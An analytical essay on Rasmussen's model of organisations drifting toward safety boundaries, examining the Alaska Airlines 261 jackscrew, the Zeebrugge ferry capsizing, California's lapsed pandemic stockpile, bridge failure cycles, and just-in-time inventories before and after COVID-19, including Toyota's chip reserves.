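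Scott Snook's *practical drift* describes how groups grow apart as local units adapt central rules to their own conditions, as Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* explains. For example, two hospital wards might each rewrite the same handover form to suit their patients. This would cause no trouble for years, until an evacuation forced the wards to work together and neither could read the other's notes. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes this combination of gradual decoupling and a sudden need for tight coupling. Looser coupling usually protects a system, but it can become a hazard when the parts have to act together.

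The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who coined the term *drift into failure*, emphasises that the organisations meant to prevent accidents can take part in the drift. His example in *Why we need new accident models* is the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 in 2000. The airline had lengthened its maintenance intervals step by step, with the regulator's agreement. Dekker explains that each step looked sensible because an airline can immediately measure the time and money it saves by servicing an aircraft less often, but has no similar measure of the safety it gives up. Each safe landing then seems to confirm that the change was harmless.

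Rasmussen's model explains why departures from the standard mostly go in the cheaper direction. Vaughan explains why people stop noticing these departures, but that alone does not explain their direction.

### Can anyone find the boundary before an accident?

Rasmussen's remedy requires people to know where the boundary is. Cook and Rasmussen concede that only accidents give unambiguous information about its position. If that were always true, the remedy would be useless for the most serious hazards, because people would need an accident to locate the boundary.

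Rasmussen's answer depends on the kind of hazard. For nuclear and chemical plants with well-defined dangers and technical defences, engineers can work out in advance the conditions that keep an accident improbable, and the company can then monitor those conditions as limits. The safety analysis for the pump plant assumes that the automatic valve fails one time in a hundred, so testing the valve directly checks whether the plant still matches the analysis. Rasmussen wanted companies to keep such analyses up to date with data from daily operation, instead of using them mainly to win approval for a new plant. He wrote that methods of finding the boundary for less structured work still needed research.

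A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, can serve as a similar reference point. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of automation that operates while an aircraft is on a runway. To fit in more flights, operators might delay the point at which the automation disengages. If no accident follows, they may not see this as a violation, although it breaks a condition in the safety case. Somebody who compares actual operations with the safety case can spot the drift without knowing exactly where an accident would occur. This works only if the original conditions were right and somebody keeps making the comparison.

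The boundary is harder to find when the system keeps changing. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, identifies two obstacles in software. First, engineers often change a system's architecture so much that a monitoring tool is out of date before a rare failure occurs. Second, many useful signals are shares of a total, which a simple alarm can misread. For example, if a team keeps testing for 30 hours a week while its total work grows from 100 to 150 hours, testing falls from 30% to 20% of its work. Whether that is dangerous depends on what the team did with the extra 50 hours.

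Counting near misses could reveal the boundary with less harm than accidents do. Dekker doubts that this helps much in very safe systems, among which he includes Western commercial aviation. Once a departure from the standard has become routine, nobody reports it as an incident. He argues that accidents in such systems grow out of normal work. If so, a fall in reported near misses could mean that the system is safer or that people have stopped noticing them. Outsiders may be better at noticing drift. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* proposes using patients' reports to detect it in hospitals, since patients have not got used to the staff's habits.

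### What the model rules out

A more serious criticism is that the model can explain almost anything. It can attribute an accident at a company under heavy cost pressure to drift, and it can explain the absence of an accident by supposing that the company has not drifted far enough yet or that its safety campaign held the pressure back. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* reports that supporters of Perrow's theory of accidents considered a similar theory, disaster incubation theory, useful only in hindsight. In that theory too, organisations gradually move to the boundary of acceptable behaviour as good safety records make them complacent. Grotan (2011), in *The stratified and dialectical anatomy of organizational resilience*, calls practical drift and the normalisation of deviance "powerful metaphors", and reports the objection that investigators have much fuzzier clues to follow when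 there has been no accident.

Rasmussen's own observation that workers depart from written procedures strengthens this criticism. If workers do this everywhere, finding departures at a wrecked plant is weak evidence that they caused the accident. He supported his claim of systematic migration with court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. These were all disasters, so his claim is open to Perrow's objection that nobody checks the plants without accidents.

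Defenders reasonably reply that drift is a tendency people can measure and resist. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's version of this argument. She holds that systems tend to migrate toward higher risk, but that designers can prevent this and operators can detect it through leading indicators, which are measurements that change before an accident. Rasmussen also insisted that researchers must study one type of hazard at a time, because the boundary and the people who control it differ by type. On this view, his diagram is a guide to what to measure in a particular plant.

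With such measurements, researchers could test three of the model's predictions. If cost pressure rises and nothing counteracts it, practice should not stay the same for decades. Margins should not widen during long periods without accidents, unless some other force explains it. Protections whose failure nobody sees should decay faster than protections in daily use. Evidence against any of these predictions would count against the model. But the model doesn't specify how fast margins shrink, so a regulator can't use it to estimate whether a buffer is likely to last two years or fifty.

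### Industries that grew safer under competition

Commercial aviation is a counterexample to any theory in which competition always erodes safety. Airlines have competed hard on price for decades, and flying has become much safer.

Rasmussen's theory also allows for forces that oppose this drift. He noted that safety in areas such as air travel, rail and hotel fires improves because people analyse each major accident and change the design. Public accidents also push an organisation's working limit back from the danger point. Cook and Rasmussen describe American commercial aviation and nuclear power as industries that keep their margins fairly fixed, hold their operating point steady and share an accurate picture of where it is. Regulators also watch these industries closely. Better technology can move the boundary itself further away, although Cook and Rasmussen warn that organisations may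 use up the gain by operating closer to the new boundary.

This explanation is plausible, but it comes after the fact, and a critic could fairly ask what outcome it would not cover. It does imply that an industry that has stayed safe under price pressure will have strong regulators, a record of investigating and learning from accidents, or technology that improves faster than companies use up the gains. An industry that kept its safety margins without any of these would be a real problem for Rasmussen's model.

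Learning from accidents works only when they are frequent enough to study and small enough for the industry to survive. For rare and very large accidents, Rasmussen thought that companies could not wait for experience and would have to rely on predictive analysis and independent defences, but he expected those defences to decay under cost pressure. He also worried that technology was changing faster than management, and management faster than law. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules, so in a fast-changing industry the rules that counter cost pressure may describe equipment that companies no longer use.

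## Accidents and lapsed stockpiles: what case histories show

Rasmussen's model implies that people give up a safety margin in steps that each look sensible at the time. In a few cases, the surviving records of dates, approvals and the evidence people relied on are detailed enough to check this.

### The jackscrew on Alaska Airlines flight 261

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard. A motor on the MD-83 tilts the horizontal tail by turning a long screw, the jackscrew, inside a nut. The nut's threads had worn away, and when they failed, the pilots lost control of the aircraft's pitch. No other part did the same job, so safety depended on mechanics greasing the jackscrew and measuring how loosely it sat in the nut, which shows how much the threads have worn.

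The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, traced how often the airline did each task. It published its findings in its full accident report and in *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The intervals below are in flight hours, and a dash marks a year with no recorded change.

| Year | Greasing the jackscrew | Checking the nut for wear |
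|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | – |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 26 months (about 6,400) |
| 1991 | 1,200 | – |
| 1994 | 1,600 | – |
| 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550) | 30 months (about 9,550) |
| 2000, after the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

Investigators could not establish what evidence, if any, the airline had offered for lengthening its greasing interval in 1988, 1991 and 1994, or its wear-check interval in 1988. In 1996, the FAA inspector responsible for the airline accepted an eight-month greasing interval because the manufacturer had just lengthened its recommended interval to 3,600 hours. But the group that set the new figure had not considered the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and the design engineers did not know about the change.

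To justify the longer wear-check interval, the airline gave the FAA the maintenance histories of five aircraft. Nobody analysed the wear check separately, because it was part of a large package of tasks whose interval the airline wanted to extend as a whole. Because of these histories, the airline kept two tasks at shorter intervals, both greasing jobs on other parts that had given trouble. The jackscrew had no history of trouble, and in the NTSB's view, the airline and the FAA had apparently treated that as sufficient reason to check it less often. Three weeks after the crash, the airline still gave "demonstrated reliability" as its reason for greasing the jackscrew less often, according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000).

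The airline also flew its aircraft more hours each month. The interval between wear checks grew by 15% in months, from 26 to 30, but by about half in flight hours. At the 1988 rate of flying, 30 months would have meant about 7,400 hours instead of 9,550, so most of the increase came from heavier use. The airline had no limit in flight hours that would have brought the check forward.

At the expected rate of wear, even the long interval left a wide margin. The manufacturer expected a nut to lose about 0.001 inch of thread per 1,000 hours and allowed 0.040 inch of play. A nut at that limit would have reached about 0.049 inch after another 9,000 hours, and the threads do not begin to slip until about 0.093 inch. But this calculation assumes that the screw is properly greased.

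In September 1997, mechanics in Oakland measured the play in the accident aircraft's nut at exactly 0.040 inch. A later measurement gave 0.033 inch, and the aircraft returned to service with the same nut. Dekker notes that Oakland had no replacement in stock. The aircraft flew nearly 9,000 more hours before it crashed, about two months before its next check was due. Under the manufacturer's limit of roughly 7,000 hours between checks, mechanics would have checked the nut at least 1,800 hours before the accident.

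Mechanics were due to grease the jackscrew three times in that period, compared with about 18 times at the 1987 interval. The mechanic who last greased it told investigators that the job took about an hour, although Boeing estimated 4.5 person-hours. When they asked how he knew he had done it properly, he answered, "I don't." According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, investigators found the passage that carries grease to the nut plugged with dry residue. A blocked passage could have made all 18 greasings ineffective, but more visits would have given mechanics more chances to notice the blockage.

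### The ferry that sailed with its doors open

The Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium on the evening of 6 March 1987 with her bow doors open. As she gathered speed, water poured onto the car deck, and she capsized less than half an hour after sailing, killing 193 people. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The officer supervising the loading had gone to the bridge without seeing the doors close, and the captain, who could not see them from there, assumed they were shut.

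A public inquiry under Mr Justice Sheen traced the causes back through the company. The ship had been built for the Dover–Calais route, where ramps served both vehicle decks at once. Zeebrugge had a single ramp that could not always reach the upper deck, so the crew flooded tanks in the bow to lower it. A pump that could empty the tanks quickly would have cost £25,000, which the company thought too much, so the ship left with her bow still low in the water.

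Ships on the Calais route had three officers under the captain, but the company reasoned that two were enough on the Zeebrugge route because the crossing took longer. With only two, the officer in charge of loading also had to be on the bridge before departure, so his duties overlapped. In August 1986 the operations manager at Zeebrugge told officers to get fully loaded ships away 15 minutes early.

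In 1985 one of the company's captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. Managers replied with jokes. One asked whether the crew needed an indicator to show that the man on the doors was awake and sober. Days after the disaster, the company fitted lights to the sister ships.

Rasmussen diagrammed these decisions, from the shipyard, the harbours, the truck companies and the passenger office down to the captain. Nobody could see the whole diagram in their daily work. Whoever refused the pump could assume that the ship would sail with her doors shut. Whoever refused the lights could assume that a crewman would shut the doors and an officer would check them, but having fewer officers weakened that check. Each assumption was reasonable as long as nobody else had made a similar saving.

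The company had also had warnings. Unlike the jackscrew, the doors had a history of trouble, and the inquiry learned of at least five earlier sailings with doors open. In one case, in 1983, the crewman responsible had apparently fallen asleep. Nobody had died on these sailings, so managers could read them as evidence that a ship could survive sailing with its doors open, but the ships had been lucky with their speed, trim and sea.

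### California's stockpile

California bought its emergency medical reserve in 2006, when officials feared a bird flu pandemic. The state acquired 50 million N95 masks, 2,400 ventilators, 21,000 patient beds and three 200-bed mobile hospitals (CalMatters, 2020). A reporter who traced the budget records told the Center for Public Integrity that the programme cost more than $200 million to set up. Upkeep came to about $5.8 million a year, roughly 3% of the purchase cost. The mobile hospitals had cost $18.3 million and needed $1.7 million a year, according to the Sacramento Bee's *CA's mobile hospitals losing funding, time* (2012).

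A recession then reduced the state's income, and in 2011 legislators had to close a budget gap of $27.1 billion, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Final Action Report*. The $5.8 million for upkeep was about 1/4,700 of that gap. The governor's budget for 2011–12 removed the $1.7 million for the mobile hospitals (State of California 2011). The agency responsible for them could hardly find that money elsewhere, because its general-fund operating appropriation was only $3.0 million in 2010–11, according to the State of California's budget table *Emergency Medical Services Authority*.

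Assemblywoman Bonnie Lowenthal objected to the cut in the Los Angeles Times' *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011). She wrote that legislators of both parties had agreed to it, and that without upkeep the hospitals would be almost useless in an emergency because staff would first have to recalibrate the equipment and replace the medicines. She also wrote that the state had bought the hospitals for a flu pandemic that "did not occur". There was a swine flu pandemic in 2009, but it was mild.

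The state found money for one more year. Then, the Idyllwild Town Crier (2013) reported, the agency's director told a Senate subcommittee in March 2013 that there was no plan to maintain the hospitals in the next budget, and the agency said it had moved the only one in Southern California elsewhere to save money. The state also gave the ventilators away.

In late March 2020, the number of Californians in intensive care with COVID-19 doubled between a Friday and a Saturday. Hospitals rationed masks. The public broadcaster KQED reported that the federal government sent Los Angeles County 170 ventilators that did not work. Some of the state's old reserve had survived, and the health department released millions of N95 masks, many past their expiry date. In early April, California lent 500 ventilators to other states. The missing ventilators therefore probably did less harm that spring than officials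 had feared in March, but hospitals did run short of masks.

Even so, the upkeep looks like good value. If a severe pandemic comes once a century, spending $5.8 million a year would break even by preventing $580 million of harm in that pandemic, or about $15 for each Californian at the time. The break-even amount would be higher if the $5.8 million did not cover replacing expired masks and medicines.

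This is the clearest case of people dropping a buffer during a quiet period, because the date, the sum and the consequence of the decision are all known. But the budget papers do not explain why legislators chose this item over others, and neither former governor Jerry Brown nor the administration in office in 2020 would defend the decision on the record. Lowenthal's article supports the view that the stockpile was vulnerable because nobody had needed it, but that is still an inference. No competitor was involved, and a public body short of money can remove a buffer as readily as a firm under pressure from rivals.

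### Do bridges fail every thirty years?

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker proposed that buffers in bridge design disappear at regular intervals. They pointed to the collapses of the Dee Bridge at Chester in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, which came 32, 28 and 33 years apart. Thirty years later, in 1970, two steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction, one at Milford Haven in Wales and the other in Melbourne. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian of engineering, made the idea widely known.

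The proposed mechanism resembles a drift away from caution. Engineers introduce a new type of bridge cautiously. It works, so their successors build longer and slimmer versions, until an effect that hardly mattered in the early ones causes a collapse. Thirty years is about the length of a career, so by the time a bridge collapses, the people who knew why the first designs were cautious have retired.

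The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge cut costs without knowing that they were also removing a safety margin. Suspension bridges had been getting slimmer for years. The state's engineer planned to stiffen the deck with trusses 25 feet deep, but a leading consultant replaced them with girders 8 feet deep, which cut the estimate from about $11 million to $8 million. Four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles an hour twisted it apart. The designers had allowed for the sideways push of a much stronger wind, but they did not understand how a light, narrow deck could start to oscillate.

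The Tay Bridge and Quebec Bridge collapses fit this pattern less well. The designer of the Tay Bridge made almost no allowance for wind, and the foundry supplied defective castings. At Quebec, engineers lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating the weight, and work continued after people on site noticed parts bending. These were mainly errors and failures of supervision, which would have made even a cautious early design of the same type unsafe.

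The strength of the even spacing as evidence depends on how many collapses Sibly and Walker could reasonably have picked from. The average gap is just under 31 years, and every gap is within 9% of it. Five collapses at random times would be that evenly spaced only about once in 2,800 tries. But if there were 20 notable collapses to choose from, all at random times, there would be 15,504 ways to pick five, and on average five or six of those sets would be at least as regular, though not all with gaps of thirty years. With only ten collapses to choose from, even one such set would be unusual. There were certainly other collapses besides the five they used. A railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, fell in 1876 and killed about 90 people, and the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River fell in 1967 and killed 46.

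Sibly and Walker could reply that they chose collapses that exposed the limits of a type of design. That is a sensible criterion, but someone has to judge after each collapse whether it qualifies. Their pattern also pointed to another failure around 2000. In June of that year, London's new Millennium Bridge swayed so much under pedestrians that its operators closed it two days after it opened. It was a new form of bridge, and its designers had underestimated the effect that made it sway, but it did not fall and engineers fixed the problem with dampers. If this confirms the prediction, it's hard to see what would have counted against it. Four gaps between collapses are also too few to establish a thirty-year cycle. The proposed mechanism is more plausible than the timetable, and it doesn't require failures to come at regular intervals.

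### How the buffers went, and what else was to blame

The stockpile was removed outright. At Alaska Airlines, managers thinned two margins, and busier aircraft used up more of one of them. The final greasing was a case of erosion, because the airline recorded the task as done although it had not protected the nut. One mechanic did the work and signed for it, and no inspector checked it. Checks that depend on one unobserved person erode easily, as the safety driver's monitoring did in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

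At Zeebrugge, the company ran its ships harder, with faster departures and fewer officers, and the check on the doors had eroded. Its refusals to buy a pump and indicator lights don't fit any of the four ways to lose a buffer, because it never had them. Cost pressure can also prevent a system from gaining buffers, which a list of lost buffers would miss.

The evidence of cost pressure varies in strength. For Zeebrugge it includes a price and a memo, and for California a line in a budget. For Alaska Airlines, the NTSB traced the approvals in its letter but did not attribute any of the extensions to cost-saving. Dekker does, which is plausible, but the direct saving on greasing was small. Extending the interval from 500 to 2,550 flight hours saved about six greasings a year, or roughly 28 hours of labour, per aircraft. The airline would have saved much more by bringing aircraft into the hangar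 less often for the larger packages of tasks.

Other causes also contributed heavily to these accidents. The makers of the MD-83 and the regulator had never treated the complete loss of the nut's threads as a failure to design against, so a single worn part could destroy the aircraft however much the airline spent on maintenance. The NTSB found that the FAA's surveillance of the airline had been deficient for at least several years, and the NTSB's acting chairwoman said that the FAA had "failed miserably", as The Seattle Times reported in *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002). The captain of the Herald routinely assumed that all was well unless somebody told him otherwise, a practice that would have cost nothing to change.

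Removing the cost pressure would therefore have helped in some cases more than in others. Money for upkeep would have kept California's hospitals ready for use. Mechanics would probably have caught the worn nut if maintenance intervals had been shorter, but the design would still have had a single point of failure. The NTSB wanted the FAA to require a fail-safe device, if practicable, partly because airlines could later lengthen the new, shorter intervals too.

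### Cases picked because they ended badly

All of these cases are on record because something went wrong, but the Alaska Airlines investigation offers a partial comparison. The airline had the second-longest interval between wear checks of any operator of that aircraft family, so at least one other went longer and did not have this accident. The manufacturer recommended a longer greasing interval than Alaska Airlines used. Stretching the intervals made the accident more likely, but clearly was not enough to cause one. Conversely, two nuts on a Hawaiian Airlines aircraft wore out at 15 and 8 times the expected rate because grit had got into the grease. Mechanics found the wear in time, and few people outside aviation have heard of it.

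Hindsight also makes the path to an accident look steadier than it was. Dekker writes that the greasing interval rose to 1,000 hours in 1987, but according to the NTSB's report it fell that year, from 700 hours to 500, and reached 1,000 only in 1988. The size of the increase depends on the starting point. The final interval was more than eight times the 300 hours in the manufacturer's 1964 specification, where Dekker starts, but less than four times the airline's own 700 hours in 1985. It was still shorter than the manufacturer recommended in 1996, and that was the comparison the inspector had when accepting it.

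Rasmussen's diagram of Zeebrugge has a similar problem. It includes excess passengers as a threat to the ship's stability, and captains had complained about overcrowding on other sailings. But the Herald carried about 460 passengers on the night of the disaster, roughly a third of her capacity. Someone looking back after an accident will find many cost-cutting measures, including some that did not contribute to it.

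Suppose 500 of 1,000 firms trim a safety margin, and over twenty years ten of them have a disaster, compared with five of the firms that kept their margins. Trimming has doubled the risk, and investigators will find a trimmed margin in two-thirds of the disasters. But they would have found one in half of the disasters even if trimming had made no difference, and a handful of cases is too few to distinguish two-thirds from a half. Case histories will also leave out the 490 firms that trimmed their margins and saved money for twenty years without a disaster, because nobody has a reason to write reports about them.

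## Inventories before and after COVID-19

Inventory figures include firms that cut their stock and came to no harm, which accident investigations leave out. The figures cover several decades in which manufacturers deliberately cut stock, followed by a pandemic that tested how well they could cope with less.

### Just-in-time production

Toyota developed its just-in-time system after the Second World War, when Japan was rebuilding its industry. *Just-in-time for supply chains in turbulent times* (Choi, Netland and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works inside a car plant. Workers on the assembly line keep only a small supply of each part. When they use some, they fetch the same number from the workshop that makes them, which then replaces what they took.

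Toyota runs its nearby suppliers the same way. Its Camry plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, keeps hardly any seats in stock because Johnson Controls makes them as the plant needs them, and Johnson Controls keeps no stockpile either.

When low stock exposes a fault, Toyota's workers can call for help at once, and the company then looks for the cause. Distance from suppliers removes much of this benefit. If a supplier ships a large batch across an ocean, the buyer may discover three months later that all of it is defective.

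Companies around the world adopted all or part of the system in the 1980s and 1990s. The economist Pisch found that about two-thirds of manufacturing workers in France were in just-in-time supply chains from 1997 to 2006. In two American surveys, from 2007 and 2015, about 70% of the manufacturers who answered used lean methods.

### What American manufacturers gained and risked

In *Spread Too Thin*, the Federal Reserve economist Julio Ortiz (2022) measured the gains and risks to firms of adopting just-in-time inventory. He searched news reports and company filings for phrases such as "just-in-time" and "zero inventory", and checked that each document was about the firm itself and not its suppliers. This gave him the year in which each of about 200 listed American manufacturers adopted the system, more than half of them before 1990. He followed these firms from 1980 to 2018 within a larger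 panel of about 5,000 manufacturers.

After adopting, firms held about 13% less inventory relative to sales and sold about 9% more, compared with their own past and with other firms in the same industry and year. Adopters' sales and employment growth was also about 7% less volatile than other firms'.

But adopters were more sensitive to the economy. When GDP growth changed by one percentage point, sales growth changed by about 1.6 points at other firms and about 2.1 points at adopters. On this measure and a similar one for employment, adopters were 25–30% more cyclical. In a year with a severe weather disaster near a firm's headquarters, adopters lost about 3% more sales than other firms.

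A firm that places smaller, more frequent orders can be steadier than its rivals overall and still be more sensitive to the business cycle. Such orders smooth out the ups and downs that a firm creates for itself, but these largely cancel out across thousands of firms. Recessions hit all firms at once, so their effects don't cancel out, and an economy of individually steadier firms can still have deeper slumps.

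These results are correlations, and Ortiz describes them as not causal. Productive firms were probably more likely to adopt just-in-time, so some of the 9% would have occurred without it. The weather result is closer to an experiment, because firms don't choose when a storm strikes. But adopters may differ from other firms in other ways that affect how they fare in a storm, and the 3% estimate is imprecise enough that it could be due to chance.

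A later version of the paper, Ortiz's *Spread Too Thin* (2023), covers about 185 adopters among some 2,500 firms from 1971 to 2019. The 13% and 9% figures hold up. Ortiz tested sales against order backlogs instead of GDP, and found that adopters' sales were 30–50% more sensitive than other firms' when backlogs grew. After storms hit suppliers, adopters' sales fell 8.6% more than other firms' and their employment fell 6.6% more. Those figures come from Ortiz's preferred comparison, which controls for each supplier's circumstances in each year and includes only 172 firms. In a simpler comparison of 349 firms, the gap in sales was 2.5% and could be due to chance. The evidence that lean firms hold less inventory and sell more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are fragile.

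Ortiz simulated a whole economy in which firms decide whether to adopt just-in-time and how much to order. In the 2022 version, firms are worth 1.3% more than in an economy without just-in-time, but a disruption the size of COVID-19 causes a contraction about 15% deeper, which would turn a 2% fall in output into a 2.3% fall. The 2023 version makes the comparison with an economy fitted to data from 1971 to 1989, and the differences are much larger. Profits are 8.8% higher, and the disruption cuts output by 2.2% instead of about 0.5%. The gap in output narrows to about one percentage point if materials also become more expensive, as they did in 2020.

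Both versions find that lean firms earn more in normal times but make disruptions worse for the economy, though the size of the extra damage is very uncertain. *The Aggregate Effects of Global and Local Supply Chain Disruptions* (Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, 2023) also finds that disruptions do more damage when inventories are already low, using a model in which longer shipping times reduce output and raise prices.

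Even the larger estimate doesn't establish that American manufacturers became too lean. In the 2023 version, just-in-time production gives households a yearly benefit equivalent to 0.38% of their consumption, or about $50 billion at 2020 levels. The disruption costs slightly more than $300 billion in extra lost output. On those figures, the losses from lean production would exceed its benefits only if such disruptions happened more often than about once every six years. The comparison is crude because lost output is not the same as lost welfare, and the model does not include patients who go without a drug.

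### Which firms did better in the pandemic

The pandemic cut demand before it cut supply, so at first extra inventory was a burden. *The role of inventory in firm resilience to the Covid-19 pandemic* (Dodd and Liao, 2024) compares the stock market returns of 3,429 listed American firms according to the inventory each held before the crisis. From January to March 2020, firms with inventory one standard deviation higher had returns 0.024 percentage points lower per day. From May to December, their returns were 0.063 percentage points higher per day. Added up over the trading days in each period, the differences are a loss of about 1.5% and then a gain of about 11%.

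The details fit this explanation. Finished goods accounted for most of the early loss, which appeared only in industries where sales had fallen sharply. Holding inventory hurt less at firms with Chinese suppliers, whose deliveries were already at risk. Later in the year, inventory helped most at firms that reported supply-chain trouble.

Dodd and Liao found that inventory had also been a burden after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 and in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Demand had collapsed in both crises, so a manager who had learned from them would have entered 2020 believing that stock makes a crisis worse. People don't learn to keep a buffer from a crisis in which it didn't help.

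Japanese importers added stock after the pandemic began. *Global Sourcing and Firm Inventory During the Pandemic* (Zhang and Doan, 2024) used a quarterly government survey of manufacturers from 2015 to mid-2021. Importers already held more inventory relative to sales than firms that bought only at home, and the gap then widened by 5.3 percentage points. This was a substantial change, since inventory averaged 57% of a quarter's sales across all firms.

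Not all of the increase was a deliberate buffer. Finished goods made up 2.4 of the 5.3 points, and firms probably could not sell some of them. The ratio also rises automatically when sales fall. But inventories climbed again in early 2021, after production had recovered. Multinationals whose Chinese subsidiaries had cut their exports to Japan most sharply also held more stock afterwards. These firms seem to have been responding to a shortage they had experienced.

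*What are the right configurations of just-in-time and just-in-case* (Yu, Wong and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 207 manufacturers in China, conducted between July and November 2022. Managers rated how much their firm used just-in-time methods, how much it kept extra stock, spare capacity and alternative suppliers, and how well it performed against its main competitors. Both approaches were associated with better performance, but the association was about twice as strong for the extra buffers, and stronger still where shocks had been large. Firms that did a lot of both performed less well than the two separate associations would suggest. This is weak evidence of cause and effect, because managers rated their own firms at a single point in time, and a firm that is doing well can more easily afford extra stock.

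### Was just-in-time to blame for the shortages?

Choi and colleagues argue that just-in-time production was not to blame for the pandemic shortages. Toilet paper ran short early in the pandemic, although its makers had never worked just in time. They make it in long runs and store a lot of it. In March 2020 the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, tried to calm shoppers by announcing that the country had enough for ten years. Carmakers restarting their plants had to compete with electronics firms for the same chips. Companies then ordered extra chips to build reserves, which made the shortage worse. Retailers whose sales had surged ordered more of the same products and were left with too much stock when tastes changed again.

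Demand swings and poor forecasts clearly mattered, but low stock can still be partly to blame, because firms hold stock to absorb such swings. If demand rises by 20% for three months and supply does not, the surge uses up stock equal to about 18 days of normal sales. A firm holding a month's stock gets through it, while a firm holding a week's stock runs out.

The second defence is that firms' stocks were not low. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes lean methods, points out that American inventories had been rising relative to sales since 2010 and had returned to their 2000 level. It blames long supply chains instead. The Minneapolis Fed's *Death to inventories! (Long live inventories.)* describes a similar rebound as imports from China grew, and explains it as insurance against long, erratic shipping. This is evidence against the idea that competition only shrinks buffers, since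 firms under pressure from foreign rivals chose to hold more stock.

However, some of this extra inventory was not slack. Suppose a factory uses 100 parts a day and buys them from a supplier two days away, so it always has 200 parts in transit. If it switches to a supplier 40 days away by sea, it has 4,000 parts in transit, and its inventory looks much larger if it owns them during the voyage. But it has no more parts on its shelves when a ship is late. The ratio can therefore rise even as the buffer gets thinner.

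Choi and colleagues recommend using just-in-time for stable stretches of a supply chain and placing buffers where those stretches meet less reliable ones. One buffer can serve two product lines if they face different dangers, such as a trade conflict and an earthquake. If the dangers are independent and each has a 5% chance of striking in a given year, both will strike in the same year about once in 400 years. Choi and colleagues also warn against storing a little of everything. Factories did this before just-in-time, and often ran short of items they needed while holding too many they didn't.

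This is sensible advice, but it makes just-in-time hard to fault. Choi and colleagues attribute the trouble after 2020 to companies that had departed from the system's original principles, so by their reasoning a firm that ran out of parts had applied it badly. Ortiz's firms are a better guide to what happens in practice, because he counted companies as using just-in-time if they said they did. The supply-chain association ASCM (2023) takes a middle position, saying that lean manufacturing suits predictable conditions but can be taken too far when supply chains are long and unpredictable.

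Lean firms may also recover faster. In Pisch's model, every supply network holds more stock when the world becomes more uncertain, but just-in-time networks can do so more cheaply because their members already share information. Toyota is the obvious firm to test this prediction on.

### Toyota's chip stocks

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off many of Toyota's suppliers in Japan. The company estimated that the disaster might affect more than 1,200 parts and materials, and it took six months to return production outside Japan to normal. *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* (Shirouzu, Reuters) reports that Toyota then listed 500 items that needed a secure supply and required its suppliers to keep two to six months' worth of chips, depending on how long a new order would take to arrive. Toyota pays for this stock by returning part of the price cuts it demands from suppliers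 each year.

Chips ran short worldwide in late 2020. Harman, which makes audio systems and displays for cars, was short of some types of chip by November, but its agreement with Toyota required it to keep enough to supply Toyota for at least four months. Early in 2021 Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford, Honda and Stellantis all slowed or stopped some production. Toyota raised its output and increased its profit forecast for the year by 54%.

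Toyota had other advantages besides stock. Fortune (2021) describes a database of its suppliers and their suppliers, which cut the time Toyota needed to find the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours. Toyota also arranged to buy some parts from several suppliers at once. It had made its own chips for three decades and understood them better than most carmakers did. Supply Chain Dive reports that Toyota ranks parts by importance and holds more of the critical ones. One company's experience can't show how much each measure contributed to its success, but the measures support the claim that a lean firm can respond quickly. They also suggest that Toyota's speed came from preparation rather than from low stock itself.

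Toyota's advantage did not last for the whole shortage. In August 2021 it announced production cuts after COVID-19 lockdowns hit suppliers in South-East Asia, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Toyota Cuts Shows Covid Ravaging Even Best Supply Planners* (2021). Choi and colleagues note that Toyota eventually used up its chip stock and was then no better off than its rivals. A four-month stock lasts only four months if deliveries stop, or 16 months if they fall by a quarter.

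Even so, Toyota kept this buffer for almost ten years without another disaster on the scale of 2011. Its rivals may not have kept theirs. In SHINE's *Toyota rides out chip shortage as a learner*, a source close to another Japanese carmaker says that all of them took similar steps after 2011, but that Toyota "did it best, and kept it up". This is one unnamed person's account, but it fits the idea that companies cut their buffers as they forget the accident that prompted them.

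Several features probably helped Toyota's stock survive. It covered a short list of parts that the company had found it dangerous to run out of, and suppliers got something in return for holding it. It was also used regularly, because typhoons and floods disrupted Japanese chip production in the years between. Rasmussen's model predicts that protections in use will decay more slowly than those whose failure nobody sees.

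### Did the extra stock last?

During the crisis, many companies said they would change permanently. Yu and colleagues cite a 2021 McKinsey report in which 61% of firms had increased inventory, found more suppliers or moved supply closer to home, and a report by the software company SAP in which about 84% of British firms planned to move away from just-in-time.

The US Census Bureau's ratio of business inventories to monthly sales is one way to check whether such a change lasted. A ratio of 1.4 means firms hold enough stock to cover 1.4 months of sales, or about 43 days. The ratio was a little below 1.4 in 2019 and fell to roughly 1.25 in 2021, when demand surged and goods arrived late. Firms then rebuilt their stocks, and by September 2024 the ratio was back to 1.40, according to CME Group (2025).

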